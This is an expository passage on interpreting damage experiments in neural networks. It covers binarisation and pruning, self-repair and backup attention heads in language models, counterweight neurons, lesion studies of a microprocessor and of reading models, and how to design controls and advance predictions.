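Defenders can reply that both networks are far larger than one with 64 hidden neurons, and that the claim was about the networks that ordinary training produces. That narrower claim is correct, since ordinary training on 7 and 9 does produce networks that depend on the sizes of their weights. But then the accuracy lost to binarisation depends on both the task and the training method, although Jankowski and colleagues propose it as a measure of the task.

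Training 64-neuron networks with binary weights on both digit pairs would distinguish between the two explanations. If both networks reached about 98% accuracy, the collapse would be a product of ordinary training. If training succeeded on 0 and 7 but failed on 7 and 9, telling 7 from 9 would seem to need graded weights at that width, or at least to be much harder to learn without them.

### Parts that seem useless until something else is missing

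Redundancy is the simplest reason a network can still perform well after losing a part it uses. Suppose two neurons each output 1 for a certain digit, and the next layer recognises the digit if their sum is at least 1. Removing either neuron alone changes no answers, so testing them separately would suggest that both are unused, but removing both leaves the network unable to recognise the digit.

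Something similar happens in language models, where researchers call it self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for a different prompt, and measured the score of the word that the intact model preferred. A later attention layer often contributed more to that score. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score, lowered it less. When the damaged layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so practice with missing parts can't explain the recovery.

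The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) help write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

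Gong and colleagues also proved that the usual measurements on an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup head from a head that does nothing. They therefore measured the effect of removing each remaining head both with and without the three main heads present, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the main heads were absent. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model achieved 67%, where 50% is chance.

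Self-repair can occur without a backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and found that the repair was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. They attribute a substantial part of it, perhaps 30%, to the final layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. For example, the right word might have a score of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5. If removing that head makes the other contributions grow by 2%, the new score is $1.02\times14.5$, or 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the model has changed what it does.

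### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts involved in self-repair were already pushing against the removed part, and that its removal makes them push less rather than switching them on. To test this, they gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53 to 57% of its preference for the right verdict. They then varied the damage gradually by setting those neurons to different values, and measured how much other neurons contributed to the verdict.

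The values lie on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ it has the value it takes for the opposite statement, and at $\lambda=0$ it is halfway between. For example, if a neuron outputs 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, an output of 2 carries no information about which statement the model has read. Setting the neuron to zero, a standard way to remove it, puts it at $\lambda=-2$. This is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces, so the experimenter has added wrong information instead of just removing the neuron's information.

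Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of another neuron $r$ mostly followed a straight line between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=-1$:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

A neuron with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Of the 81 tested parts that the damage could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion applies only to the sample, because the parts were selected for favouring or suppressing words related to truth and falsity.

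This partly conflicts with the description of backups as dormant, but the formula can accommodate both. A part with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing in the intact model, 1 at the halfway point and 2 after a full reversal. If it were measured only before damage and after a full reversal, it would look like a backup that had switched on. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The two accounts still differ on normalisation, which explains at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda measured a different quantity in different models, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

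The linear response to damage is relevant to the study of sharp transitions. Most experiments on self-repair have used only two levels of damage, which cannot distinguish a threshold from a steady response.

### Passing one test and failing another

A damaged network can also keep its score because the test does not measure the abilities it has lost. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeatedly pruned and retrained image networks to find the highest sparsity at which accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpruned network's. They then repeated the search with images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes. The table gives the results for magnitude pruning, with the figures for altered images averaged over the types of change.

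| Network | Training and test data | Highest safe sparsity, normal images | Highest safe sparsity, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 appears to need only 2% of its weights on normal images, but it needs about 19% on altered ones. Under some kinds of noise, almost none of ResNet-20's weights could be removed safely. WRN16-8 could safely lose the same share of its weights as VGG16 on normal images, but that share fell much less on altered images, so tests on normal images could not have predicted the difference between the two networks.

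This failure was modest. The half-point margin is strict, and pruning added at most about two or three percentage points of error on altered images beyond its effect on normal ones. Pruned networks also behaved more like the original network than a separately trained one did. They matched its answers more often on noisy images, and could usually recognise an image from the tenth of its pixels that the original relied on most. When Liebenwein and colleagues included some of the alterations in training and retraining, safe sparsity became more stable, though it stayed low for some alterations left out of training. The removed weights were therefore not strictly necessary for robustness either, although they had contributed to it in networks trained only on normal images.

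### Lesions in processors and in models of reading

Neuroscientists have long drawn similar conclusions from brain injuries. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested this reasoning on a device whose workings are fully known. They simulated the 6502, a processor used in many early home computers and games consoles, running three video games, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game because they took part in an elementary operation, such as adding two digits, that the other games happened not to need. It would therefore be a mistake to infer, by the usual reasoning, that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is specialised for that game.

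The lesion results were correct, since the game did stop without those transistors, but they don't show that the processor is organised by game. Damage experiments on neural networks have the same limitation. An experimenter who tests a network only on digits will describe every part in terms of digits. More tests would help, especially ones that separate elementary operations instead of whole tasks.

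Neuropsychologists identified another difficulty. A patient who loses ability A but keeps ability B may use separate mechanisms for the two, or A may be harder, so that any damage to a shared mechanism affects it first. The same can happen in a network whose easy and hard tasks share everything. In the margin model from earlier, suppose damage halves the average margin on both tasks but leaves the spread unchanged. Accuracy falls from over 99.9% to 97.7% on a task whose average margin was four times the spread, but from 97.7% to 84.1% on a task where it was only twice the spread.

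The traditional safeguard is a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs A more and another impairs B more. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, but they still do not establish separate mechanisms. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined a network that read concrete and abstract words through the same connections. Damage between spelling and meaning impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which help the network settle on a known meaning, impaired concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words had richer meanings in this model and relied more on clean-up.

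The digit experiments provide only the weaker kind of evidence. Pruning, noise, binarisation and the same-sign shuffles all harmed the hard-task networks more than the easy-task ones. This would happen if both groups shared a vulnerability that grows with task difficulty, but also if they stored their tasks differently. A type of damage that harmed the easy-task networks more would be much more informative, but nobody has reported one.

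### Controls that strengthen the inference

Random damage used as a control should match the original damage in how much it disturbs the network, as well as in the number of weights affected. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three heads under study in depth, effect on the task and effect on the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads. A backup outranked another head only 40% of the time, compared with 94% when the three heads under study were removed. The backups therefore responded to the loss of particular heads, not to the severity of the damage.

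Jankowski and colleagues found that removing the smallest weights before binarisation raised accuracy, while removing the same number of random weights or of the largest weights did not. The choice of weights therefore matters, but the comparison did not control for the size of the disturbance, which is greater when large weights are removed.

Noise can be matched more closely to binarisation by comparing the cosine between the original and altered weights. For Gaussian weights, binarisation gives a cosine of about 0.80. Adding independent noise whose standard deviation is $r$ times that of the weights gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is 0.80 when $r=0.75$. For an MNIST network whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.06, the matching uniform noise lies between about −0.08 and 0.08, a range the group's noise experiment already covers. If the unbinarised hard-task networks stay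 accurate at that noise level, binarisation does some harm that noise of the same size does not. If they also fall to 50%, they may be fragile to any disturbance of that size.

An experimenter can test how much a result depends on the scale of the stored weights by damaging many rescaled versions of the same network. To make each version, the experimenter multiplies each ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a random positive number, divides its output weights by the same number, and checks that the network's answers have not changed. The experimenter can also standardise the network before any damage by rescaling every neuron's input weights to the same total size. The hard-task recovery would be more convincing if it appeared at about the same sparsity in the original and standardised networks.

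If retraining without F restores performance, the task did not require F, even though the trained network depended on it. The speed of recovery should be compared with how quickly a network with fresh random weights and the same missing connections learns. If that network learns just as quickly, the surviving weights contributed little to the recovery, though the pattern of connections may still have been useful.

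If two kinds of damage produce the same result, their agreement is informative only if they have different side effects. Binarisation and the same-sign shuffle remove the same thing but affect scale differently, so their agreement helps to rule out scale as the explanation and little else. Restoring a damaged part often complements the first test better than destroying that part in a second way. Zhou and colleagues did this by putting original hidden states back into quantised language models.

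Damage experiments are better evidence of what a network has learned when the predictions are made in advance, because with enough kinds of damage and enough ways to measure it, some result will fit almost any account. Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts to test from the model's weights before running any damage. They fitted each line to measurements at three values of $\lambda$ and fixed it before measuring at two values in between. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the range over which a part's contribution varied. Because the new values lay between the old ones, other smooth curves might have predicted the results equally well, but the test would have revealed a threshold in the wrong place.

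The digit experiments could use a similar test. If similar classes are fragile because they share most of their bright pixels, the amount of shared brightness should predict which of the 45 pairs in Fashion-MNIST lose most accuracy to binarisation. The networks' accuracy before binarisation could also be used to rank the pairs. An experimenter could write down both rankings before binarising any networks, then check which one predicts better on the pairs where they disagree.
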